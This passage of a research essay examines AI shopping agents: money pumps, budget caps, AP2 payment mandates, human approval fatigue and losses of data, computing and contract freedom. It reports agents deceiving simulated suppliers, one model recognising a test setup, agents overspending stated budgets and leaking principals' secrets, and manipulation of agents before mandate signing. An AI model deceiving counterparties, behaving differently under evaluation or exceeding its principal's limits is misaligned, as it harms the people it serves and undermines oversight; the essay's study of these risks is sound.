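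None of these studies took money from a model through a cycle of trades. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) comes closest, as it tests whether a model will give up value for an arbitrary preference. The model reads that Tenits and Tanas are currencies of equal value but that people prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. It then chooses between a gamble that pays 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chance and a certain payment in Tenits worth 100%, 80% or 50% of the gamble. A model that takes 5 Tenits gives up half the value to get the favored currency.

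A second group of prompts reverses the preference. If a seller could change an agent's preference between trades by rewriting the description, he could buy its Tanas for few Tenits and then buy its Tenits for few Tanas. Testing this would require consecutive trades with a running balance. Retesting the same model after the loss, as Chu and Chu did with people, would also be useful.

### Coherence without market losses

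In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had more consistent preferences, although no seller took money from them in the experiment. Their utilities were also more similar to each other, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because the models learned from much of the same text. If general training makes models consistent, spending caps can't remove that source of consistency, because a cap affects only what an agent loses when it trades.

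Training on human feedback may also make a language model more consistent, without the model losing money. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model that scores each answer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this method forces the reward model's comparisons to be transitive. That consistency may carry over to the language model. But the Llama results are evidence against assuming that it will, since only the versions with extra training chose intransitively.

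The link between capability and consistency is also only a correlation. Larger models differ from smaller ones in data and training as well as size, so it is unclear what made them more consistent.

Capability may even make one kind of inconsistency worse. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and different sums up to five years later. Among models that gave consistent answers, a hyperbolic curve described the more capable ones increasingly well. Such a curve values an amount A in n months at

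A / (1 + k × n).

With k = 0.1, an agent values $100 in 12 months at about $45.50 and $108 in 13 months at about $47, so it prefers the $108. A year later, it values the $100 at $100 and the $108 at about $98, so it prefers the $100. A seller could charge a fee for each switch. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about delays without letting time pass, so we can only infer that models would switch.

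Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models assigned lower utility to futures in which their preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This bears on whether agents would reform their own preferences, and it resembles Bales's argument that a system has a reason not to build a successor with different preferences. But Mazeika and colleagues caution that the models' answers don't show that current models actively resist such changes.

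### Agents that buy from other agents

Researchers use simulated markets to test whether agents choose well when sellers compete for their attention. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built one at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. Agents acting for up to 100 customers sought Mexican food or building contractors from agents acting for up to 300 businesses. A customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

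Each agent knew the average price of what its customer wanted and had instructions to maximize

V × F − P,

where P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price. For a meal that costs $20 on average, the right order at that price is worth $20 to the customer. The same order from a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $20. The instructions therefore gave the agent a goal, not a spending limit.

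GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they were given the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search, and worse still with more search results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

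All the models also strongly favored the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave businesses a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than offering better quality. An agent that takes the first offer may buy from a different restaurant if the same offers arrive in another order, which no fixed ranking of the restaurants can explain. A fast seller can profit from this without leading the agent through a cycle of trades. A cap would limit the price of each meal but wouldn't stop the agent from buying the wrong one.

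Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that a product's position on a web page also affects agents' choices. Their agents chose from eight products in two rows of four, with positions, prices, ratings and labels varied at random. All three main models favored the top row, but they differed in which columns they favored. The estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that it would be about 8.7 times as likely to choose a product at the top left as an identical one at the bottom right.

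Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their bias. The bias also remained when they received a ranked list of data instead of a page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a provider would have to measure the bias again after each update.

The agents sometimes missed a better deal. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials. Newer models generally made fewer of these mistakes, and larger differences in price or rating also made them less common.

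Sellers can adapt to these agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions using competitors' sales data. One round of rewriting significantly increased a product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. A spending cap would do little to discourage this, since a better description can change which product an agent chooses within any budget.

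### How often agents exceed a stated budget

In the experiments so far, models chose products at fixed prices or from sellers' offers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models haggle. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, played both buyer and seller for 50 products drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and instructions to reject any deal above it.

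Each product was tested at five budgets. For headphones with a retail price of $150 and a wholesale cost of $100, the budgets would be $180, $150, $125, $100 and $80. At $80, the buyer should walk away, because any seller who accepted would lose money. A conversation could last up to 30 rounds, and GPT-4o tracked the latest price and judged whether the buyer and seller had agreed.

| Buyer's model | Rate of deals above budget |
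|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

These limits were only instructions, and nothing outside the model could stop a payment. Under AP2, a payment of $130 against a $125 limit would fail the amount check even if the buyer had agreed to it. The results show how often such a check would be needed, but they don't show how well it would work.

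The violation rates don't apply directly to ordinary shopping, because all the violations occurred at the three budgets below the full retail price. The rates also don't fall consistently as capability rises. The weakest models exceeded their budgets most often, but GPT-4o-mini did so less often than o3, the strongest negotiator.

With larger budgets, some buyers revealed the amount when sellers asked and then paid more than the retail price. An agent with the $180 budget, for example, might pay $170 for the $150 headphones, and a payment rule would allow it. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

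Buyers also negotiated smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly nine percentage points. Part of this is automatic, because a buyer with $125 can't stay within budget unless it gets a discount on a $150 product. But Zhu and colleagues observed that buyers with generous budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it was affordable. A principal might therefore do better to give the agent a low target price and keep the higher spending limit outside the model. AP2 makes this difficult because the agent drafts the mandate that contains the limit.

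Better bargaining reduces losses without making an agent's preferences more coherent. When GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid as the buyer. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, it received 14% less. A provider that wants to save its users money might improve its agents' negotiation before addressing circular preferences, especially if the agents also sell.

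Agents keep to a budget more easily when they aren't bargaining with a seller. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to choose a product within a stated budget, models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 almost never failed. Buying several items under one budget is harder. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests this with coupons that can't be combined, and agents struggled to keep track of constraints across items and to choose the best coupons. Extended reasoning modes generally helped, though not in every case.

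Agents may also spend too much of a budget on a task that is likely to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to keep estimating how much more budget they would need and to warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The models were too optimistic and kept spending. Stronger agents were only slightly better at judging their budgets, with a correlation of about 0.35. But models could learn this skill through training, so it may improve if developers reward it.

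### Why real caps don't limit simulated losses

Developers can measure how much money an agent wastes without giving it access to a real bank account. In the company Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The scores below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as of late September 2026.

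| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so even GPT-6 Astra earns only about a quarter of what seems possible. The original test, from Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), used a different measure, net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476.

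A Visa or AP2 spending limit has no effect on these scores, because no real payment takes place. If a model pays $30 in pointless fees, its balance falls by $30, even if its real users will cap its fees at $4. Developers who train on these scores, or use them to choose between versions, are selecting against losses that real caps would prevent.

Early losses can also compound. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its $500 by 31. If every dollar had grown at that average rate, $30 wasted on the first day would have cost $930 by the end. The true cost is probably lower, because one vending machine can sell only a limited amount of stock. But the model gets no new budget each month, so it is more like the traders in the market selection theorems than a shopping agent whose principal renews its mandate.

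*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also scores agents on the balance they accumulate while running online stores. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several more tests that simulate online shops or a supermarket and score agents mainly on economic results. These tests give developers more ways to select against waste, but they don't show which tests developers use in training.

An agent can also make money without being coherent. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Selecting agents by bank balance favors such behavior when it is profitable, and doesn't penalize circular preferences unless a simulated supplier exploits them.

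Models may also behave differently because they recognize the test. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It also remembered details from the paper about the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a setup. Its score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle a real shop.

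### What an agent learns from a blocked trade

A developer could build payment rules into the simulation, so that a check blocks bad trades while the model is still learning. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, this check is called a shield. What the model learns from a blocked trade depends on how the developer scores it. The calculation below covers only the simplest kind of learner and isn't an experiment on a language model.

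Suppose the learner keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each action and updates it after each attempt by

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q),

where r is the reward it received and α sets how fast it learns. Declining a headphone swap gives a reward of 0, and paying for a pointless one gives −2. Without a filter, the estimate for paying falls toward −2, and the agent learns to decline.

If a filter blocks the payment and the agent receives 0, the same as for declining, its estimates for paying and declining both settle at 0. The agent therefore doesn't learn to stop trying to pay, and it may start losing money as soon as someone removes the filter. If the developer subtracts 0.5 for each blocked attempt, the estimate for paying falls toward −0.5, so the agent learns to decline without anyone losing money.

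A filter can also remove the swap from the list of available actions. The agent then never tries the swap, so its estimate stays at its starting value. If that value is +1, the agent will pay the first time the swap becomes available. With α = 0.5, that one loss lowers the estimate to −0.5, and the agent declines the next offer.

A penalty could remove the headphone shopper's circular preferences. The approver who ranks C above B and B above A blocks only the exchange of C for A. If each blocked attempt carries a penalty, the learner comes to prefer keeping C, which gives it the same ranking as the approver. Without a penalty, it would keep trying to exchange C for A.

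A total spending cap gives the agent more to learn from because it lets some bad trades through. With a $4 cap, the agent still pays two $2 fees before the cap stops it. If the developer scores each trade separately, the agent can learn from both. But if the developer scores only the final balance, reducing losses slightly again doesn't improve the score when they would still reach the cap.

Penalizing an agent when an allowlist blocks a good offer from a new shop may also teach it to avoid new shops, even after the principal approves them. A language model might learn a broader or narrower rule than the developer intended, such as declining every exchange or declining only exchanges of headphones.

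## Tests of enforcement and human approval

The calculations so far rely on payment rules working. A $30 budget limits losses to $30 only if someone counts every payment, and an approval threshold helps only if the person who gets the request reads it.

### What a valid signature proves

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and scored them for five kinds of deployment, including a marketplace that stands in front of many sellers. They rated eight threats "high" for at least one kind of deployment.

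No complete public deployment of AP2 was available to test, and *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found no widely adopted reference implementation early in 2026. Aviv and colleagues therefore built their own test system and demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on it. Their results are good evidence that AP2 systems can fail in these ways, but they don't show how often they will, or what a card network would do about the resulting payments.

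The severity ratings seem fairly reliable. One person assigned the original scores, but when eight others scored a sample of 25 threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band. A separate automated analysis found two thirds of the catalogue's 48 threats and no new ones, although it used the same description of AP2.

A valid signature proves that nobody changed the mandate after signing, but not that the purchase matches the user's intent. The signature doesn't cover the product descriptions, tool results or messages from other agents that the shopping agent relied on when it drafted the mandate.

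The effect of manipulation on the loss bound depends on when it happens. Suppose the user has already signed a mandate for one $200 purchase and the verifiers enforce it. Someone who manipulates the agent might get it to buy worse sneakers, or to pay $200 for a $150 pair, but the user still can't lose more than $200. If the manipulation comes before signing, the limit may be wrong. In one demonstration, a user who wanted to spend at most $50 ends up approving a mandate for $80, so the loss bound is $80.

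Aviv and colleagues propose several remedies for this problem. The screen where the user approves the mandate should show the exact maximum, say so if the mandate doesn't restrict the payee, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. A merchant's text could supply a price or a fee but never justify a higher maximum. Ordinary code outside the model should decide when a departure from the user's request needs the user's attention, and developers should keep a record of every change to the agent's instructions.

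Each tool call should also carry signed proof of who is making it, payment platforms should keep different merchants' records apart, and agents should refuse to fall back to an older version of AP2. Aviv and colleagues wrote a scanner that checks an AP2 system for these weaknesses. It found 14 of the 18 weaknesses in their test.

None of this would stop the headphone seller, whose swaps can all comply with an accurate, properly signed mandate.

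### Keeping the running total

Using one mandate for more purchases than it allows scored 6.3 to 6.7 out of 10, depending on the deployment, just under the 7.0 needed for a "high" rating. The score is

0.97 × (technical severity + agent-related risk) / 2,

where the second number reflects features such as the agent's autonomy and unpredictability. Mandate reuse has a technical severity of 8.9. Misleading the agent before signing has 8.3, but it gets a higher overall score, 7.2, because it depends more on how the AI model behaves. For someone who wants a loss bound, mandate reuse is probably the more serious of the two, because it lets total spending exceed the limit the user signed.

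Even a single verifier can approve spending beyond the budget if it handles two payments at once. Suppose an agent has spent $940 of a $1,000 budget, and two of its helper programs each request $60 at the same moment. If the verifier checks both requests against the $940 total before it records either, it will approve both, and spending will reach $1,060.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested for this kind of error in AI agents that shared a budget for calls to a language model. The agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected shared counter, and in none of 30 runs with a lock, which makes each request wait until the previous one is finished. Khan also documents 63 confirmed budget overruns by agents, from 21 software projects. These cases concern computing bills, not purchases. Because Khan collected them from public bug reports, they don't show how common the problem is.

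*AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids the error by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single step. It also tracks each agent's daily, weekly and monthly spending, whereas AP2 counts each mandate separately.

A lost message can also cause agents to exceed a limit. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a principal authorizes two payments, and a coordinating program assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that the payment failed and takes back the allowance. B spends that allowance, and then A's original payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments.

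Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep counting an uncertain payment until the payment system proves that it didn't happen. At every moment, the budget has to satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = total authorized.

The disadvantage is that some unspent money may stay frozen. Zhu and Wang prove that the limit holds if, among other conditions, every payment passes through a trusted gateway. They tested the design with simulated crashes and lost messages, but not in a live payment system.

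The bound fails more badly when several verifiers each keep their own total. With v verifiers and a budget of B, the agent can spend up to

v × B.

If a $1,000 budget is tracked separately for card and UPI payments, the agent can lose up to $2,000. This higher limit also increases the incentive to fix an incoherent agent. If the agent would lose $5,000 without a cap, a complete fix saves $1,000 when the budget works and $2,000 when each provider allows the full amount.

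The providers could split the budget in advance, with $600 for the card and $400 for UPI. The $1,000 limit then holds even if they can't communicate, but a $500 purchase through UPI fails even though the card still has $600. Zhu and Wang prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. If verifiers lose contact with each other, they can't all keep approving payments from a shared balance without risking an overspend.

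*AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents that delegate work to each other, has a budget field that limits what one authorization token allows. A hundred tokens with a 50-cent limit each could therefore allow $50 in total. The protocol leaves adding up the spending to the software that runs the agents.

AP2 requires a total but relies partly on the agent to enforce it. According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent narrows its own open mandate after each successful purchase, often so far that it can't use the mandate again. When a verifier can't check a constraint and sends the purchase back to the user, spending stays under control only if the user reviews the request carefully.

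### How carefully people approve requests

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a company whose agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice without human approval but must send a $50,000 proposal for a new supplier to a person for review. Approving the proposal doesn't change the agent's limits for the next payment.

Some of the best evidence on how people handle approval requests comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes these high rates to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention.

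Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

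The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have tired of harmless warnings, or come to trust an agent whose earlier commands had all seemed fine. The study doesn't separate these explanations. Repetition can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

These numbers may not apply to payments. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they lost nothing by making a mistake, and people may be more careful with their own money. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic used the study to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

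Many people turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic study from February 2026, users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new and in over 40% after at least 750 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who trust the agent use it more.

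Experienced users still supervise the agent, however. The same summary reports that their rate of interrupting it rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something seems unusual. A principal who supervised a shopping agent this way might miss the first few swap fees but still stop the rest.

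### The cost of a lower threshold

A pump can charge $2 at a time, so a principal might lower the approval threshold to catch such small fees. But this would also create more approval requests, and each might get less attention.

Suppose an agent makes 65 payments a month. Five are for more than $50, including one of $150 for headphones that cost $120 elsewhere. The other 60 include fifteen $2 swap fees. The principal wastes $30 on the overcharge and $30 on the fees. The table compares two thresholds, using the 17% and 5% from Anthropic's study only as an illustration and assuming that each refusal saves just the money wasted on that payment.

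| | $50 threshold | $1 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per month | 5 | 65 |
| Wasted money among the payments reviewed | $30 | $60 |
| Chance of refusing each bad payment | 17% | 5% |
| Average saving | $5.10 | $3.00 |

With the lower threshold, the principal sees twice as much waste but saves less. The lower threshold would save more only if the principal still refused more than 8.5% of the bad payments.

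The saving is larger if a single refusal alerts the principal and ends the pump. At 5% per request, the chance of refusing at least one of the fifteen fees is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. The average saving on the fees then rises from $1.50 to about $9.60, and the lower threshold saves about $11.10 in total. This assumes that the chance of refusal is independent for each request. Someone who has approved nine swap fees without reading them will probably approve the tenth, so the true saving is likely to be smaller.

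Whatever the average saving, the loss bound still has to come from a budget, because the principal might approve everything.

People might review payments more carefully if they were asked to approve several at once. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for other reasons, such as disagreeing with the approach, but the higher rate at least suggests that they read them. A person who sees only the offer to exchange C for A might find it reasonable. If the provider grouped small payments into one request each evening, the same person could see that the agent had started with A and was about to pay $6 to get it back, but purchases would have to wait until the evening.

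Automated review is another option. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, and its performance didn't decline over a session. The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so a provider would have to design a payment version to detect circular trades. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

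## Losses the payment rules do not count

Even a perfectly enforced budget limits only spending. If the headphone seller offers his swaps for free, the agent makes no payment, so the swaps do not use up the budget or reach the approval threshold. The principal can still lose unpriced resources, which are things of value that an agent can give up but payment rules do not count, such as personal data, computing time or some freedom under a contract.

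### A budget limits one kind of loss

We can write what a principal has as a list of separate quantities, or vector:

h = (money, personal data, computing time, attention, contractual freedom, reputation).

Suppose each swap takes f₁ in money and fⱼ of some other resource j. If the budget leaves B for fees, the number of swaps n must satisfy n × f₁ ≤ B. The loss of resource j is then at most

B × fⱼ / f₁.

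A fee on each swap also limits the losses that the payment rules do not count, because the budget then caps the number of swaps. With $30 available, a $2 fee allows 15 swaps and a one-cent fee allows 3,000. With no fee, the budget allows any number, so a seller who wants data more than money has a reason to stop charging.

In the example below, every swap is free but takes 5,000 tokens of conversation. (A token here is a piece of text, often a short word, that a language model reads or writes, not a payment token.) Before each swap, the seller asks a question, such as where the user will wear the headphones, and the agent answers with a new fact about the user. The agent knows 20 such facts.

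| Free swaps | Fees | Facts disclosed | Tokens of conversation | Tokens processed if the agent rereads everything each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | 3 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| 15 | $0 | 15 | 75,000 | 600,000 |
| 30 | $0 | 20 | 150,000 | 2,325,000 |
| 60 | $0 | 20 | 300,000 | 9,150,000 |

The last column grows fastest because language models usually process the earlier conversation again at every step. After n swaps, the total is 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, processing 60 swaps that carry no fee costs about $27, nearly as much as the $30 in fees that the original pump could take.

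This counts as a money pump if the agent values its principal's privacy, because it ends up with the same headphones and less of something it values. An agent that places no value on privacy has lost nothing by its own standards, but its principal has lost some privacy. Making that agent's preferences consistent wouldn't protect the principal, because a coherent agent that doesn't value privacy would also answer every question.

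### Facts can't be taken back

Each swap uses up tokens, so 60 swaps cost more than 30. Data loss to one seller is limited to the 20 facts the agent knows, because the seller learns nothing from hearing the same fact twice. With 15 sellers, the limit is 300 disclosures.

A principal can't take back facts the agent has disclosed to a seller the way it can top up a spent budget. If a rule lets the agent disclose five new facts a month, a seller who keeps records will have 20 after four months. Some facts, such as last year's budget or an old address, do lose their value.

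A recipient can also pass information on. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios in which AI agents worked together on a task. When more agents were added to the original two, disclosure of protected information to the added agents reached as much as 52.2%. Nobody attacked the system; the agents passed the information along while coordinating their work.

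A count of the facts an agent states also misses what others can infer from them. *InferPriv* (2026) found that AI assistants' replies leaked substantially more through inference than through direct statements. For example, an assistant that adds an unexplained accommodation to a message may reveal a health condition without naming it.

### What a disclosed limit costs

The principal's limit is often the most costly fact an agent can reveal in a negotiation. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss by having agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal against a scripted opponent. If the agent stated its principal's limit, the opponent offered exactly that amount and refused to improve the offer.

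A careful rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available gain on average. Adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced that share to zero. If the headphone shopper's limit is $150 and the best available price is $120, the sentence raises the price from $129 to $150, which is still within the budget.

Across 17 openly available models, the agent revealed its limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Liu made the opponent harsher than today's AI negotiators, so the usual loss is probably less than $21.

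Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) found in *Used Car Salesbots?* that knowing the other side's limit could leave a negotiator worse off. When a Claude Opus 4.7 seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, the buyer got 69% of the gain and the seller 28%. GPT-5.5 and the three other models showed the same pattern. The informed side tended to concede toward the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers.

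The rules of the negotiation may explain part of the difference. In that study, both sides named a price in every round and traded at the midpoint once their offers crossed. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), agents instead took turns, and the last message could only accept or reject an offer. A GPT-5.1 seller that could make just one offer took 69% of the gain when the two sides knew only that a profitable deal was possible, and 97% when they knew each other's exact limits.

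Erdogan and colleagues also had agents exchange goods after learning either how the other side ranked the goods or exactly how much it valued them. In markets where the second agent had more room to profit at the first's expense, with GPT-6 Sol, exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total gain and lowered the first agent's by 22.5. But with Claude Sonnet 5, exact values helped both agents. So whether disclosure hurts the principal, and how much, depends on the models on both sides.

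That cost may rise as sellers' agents improve. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents to maximize profit made them stronger negotiators and more dishonest.

### Disclosure without an obvious leak

Telling an agent to keep a secret reduces leaks but does not prevent them. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) gave agents private information that mattered to their negotiation. GPT-5 revealed or hinted at 35.1% of it without a warning and 25.0% when told exactly what to protect. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 56.0% and 50.7%.

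An agent can also reveal its principal's limit without having been told what it is. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones after reading a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies often, that did not mention a budget. Another AI model then read the conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay. Across customers designed to have limits from $50 to $500, each extra $100 in the intended limit raised the estimate by about $100. When the agent was told an exact budget and instructed to keep it secret, each extra $100 raised the estimate by only about $21.

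The descriptions were designed to suggest how much each customer would spend, so real descriptions may reveal less. Still, removing every personal detail from the conversations barely changed the result. The agent's questions and reactions to prices were enough to reveal how much the customer would spend.

Agents also reveal information by clicking. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents based on GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini on the live Amazon and eBay sites. The agents revealed irrelevant personal information about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through typed text. For example, an agent told that its user is divorced might click on a product labeled "Divorce Party" while looking for something else.

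Sellers can learn more from longer conversations. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested small and mid-sized open models and found that leakage rose by up to three times between one-turn and six-turn conversations. A seller can keep an agent talking at little cost by offering free swaps.

### Computing, attention and time

The best evidence on wasted computing comes from agents that write software. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt the same set of software problems four times each. Most of the cost came from text the models read, much of it repeated. On average, the most expensive attempt at a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases costs differed by a factor of up to 30.

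The expensive attempts weren't more successful, and they involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The models' estimates of their own token use were also too low. Shopping conversations are probably shorter, but an agent that can't detect when it has stopped making progress might be just as slow to detect that it is repeating the same swaps. *ACEM* (2026), a cost model for software agents, cites reports of token bills reaching tens of thousands of dollars in a week of uncontrolled use.

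An approval threshold saves money but takes up the principal's attention. With the $1 threshold in the earlier example, the principal received 65 requests a month, which take about 22 minutes to answer at 20 seconds each. A seller can increase that time by making more offers, even if the principal refuses them all. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for privacy, where asking the user improves results but frequent questions reduce the agent's autonomy.

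Delay can also lose money. In the supply negotiations simulated in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), theory predicts that rational agents will agree within two rounds. If each further round cuts a deal's value by 10%, a $40 gain reached four rounds late is worth about $26. An agent busy swapping headphones might also miss a $30 discount elsewhere, and its payment record would then show an ordinary purchase at full price.

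AP2's expiry times limit how long the agent can pay, but not how long it can talk.

### Promises that cost nothing today

Contracts let an agent commit future money without paying now. Suppose a firm's agent chooses among three software plans, each costing $40 a month, and has the same circular preferences as the headphone shopper. The seller lets it switch for free if it extends the contract by one month each time. After twelve switches, the firm is back on its original plan and owes an extra $480.

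An agent can sign a contract that promises payments exceeding its budget. The budget may block the payments when they come due, but it doesn't cancel the contract, so the principal could owe money that the agent has no authority to pay. Whether the agent's promise binds the principal would depend on the law and the agent's authority.

An agent can cause losses that the payment rules do not count even when nobody has tricked it. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns that ten individually permitted purchases may together leave a firm dependent on one supplier, expose its data to several services, or create overlapping obligations. It also lists exclusivity, renewals and switching costs among the commitments that spending figures miss. This is Thoughtworks' judgment about what could happen, and it gives no data on how often it does.

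An agent can exceed its authority even when its purchase saves money. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent switches to a cheaper seller, it stays within the card limit but makes a purchase the company didn't approve. An allowlist would block the new seller, but would make it easier for the company to become dependent on the old one.

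### Budgets for other resources

A principal can give the agent separate budgets for computing, data and commitments. Some of these budgets are firm limits, while others only put a price on each use.

A token budget caps computing use if software outside the model enforces it and counts every call. A budget of 500,000 tokens would stop the rereading agent in the table after thirteen free swaps. The budget also limits how many questions the agent can answer, but not how much it reveals, since it could disclose all 20 facts in its first message. The amount is hard to choose when similar tasks need very different numbers of tokens, because a budget that stops a pump early will also interrupt some useful work.

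The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025 (*Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, 2026), lets online services charge for each call. When an agent requests a paid service, the server replies with the price and the payee, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment. Card fees make very small payments impractical. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard rate of 2.9% plus $0.30 at the payment company Stripe, far more than the price of a one-cent call.

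When a service charges for each call through x402, a budget can count the use of that service's computers as spending. But a price per call doesn't limit total spending, and neither does a limit on the size of each payment. For example, a price of one cent per call won't stop an agent with circular preferences that would pay $2 for each swap. A budget of B limits the agent to at most B/p calls at a price of p each.

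The protocol's "upto" option sets a maximum, and the seller deducts from it as the agent uses the service. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Mao and colleagues describe, has sessions in which the agent pays from escrow as it goes, so the deposit should limit what a session can cost. *APEX* (2026) separates the software that carries a payment from the spending policy that determines whether to make it. A principal would set the bound in that policy. None of these mechanisms puts a price on the user's data or attention.

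AP2's selective disclosure hides the list of goods from companies on the payment side by default, which bounds the personal data they can learn from the mandate itself. It doesn't cover what the agent tells a merchant or reveals by clicking.

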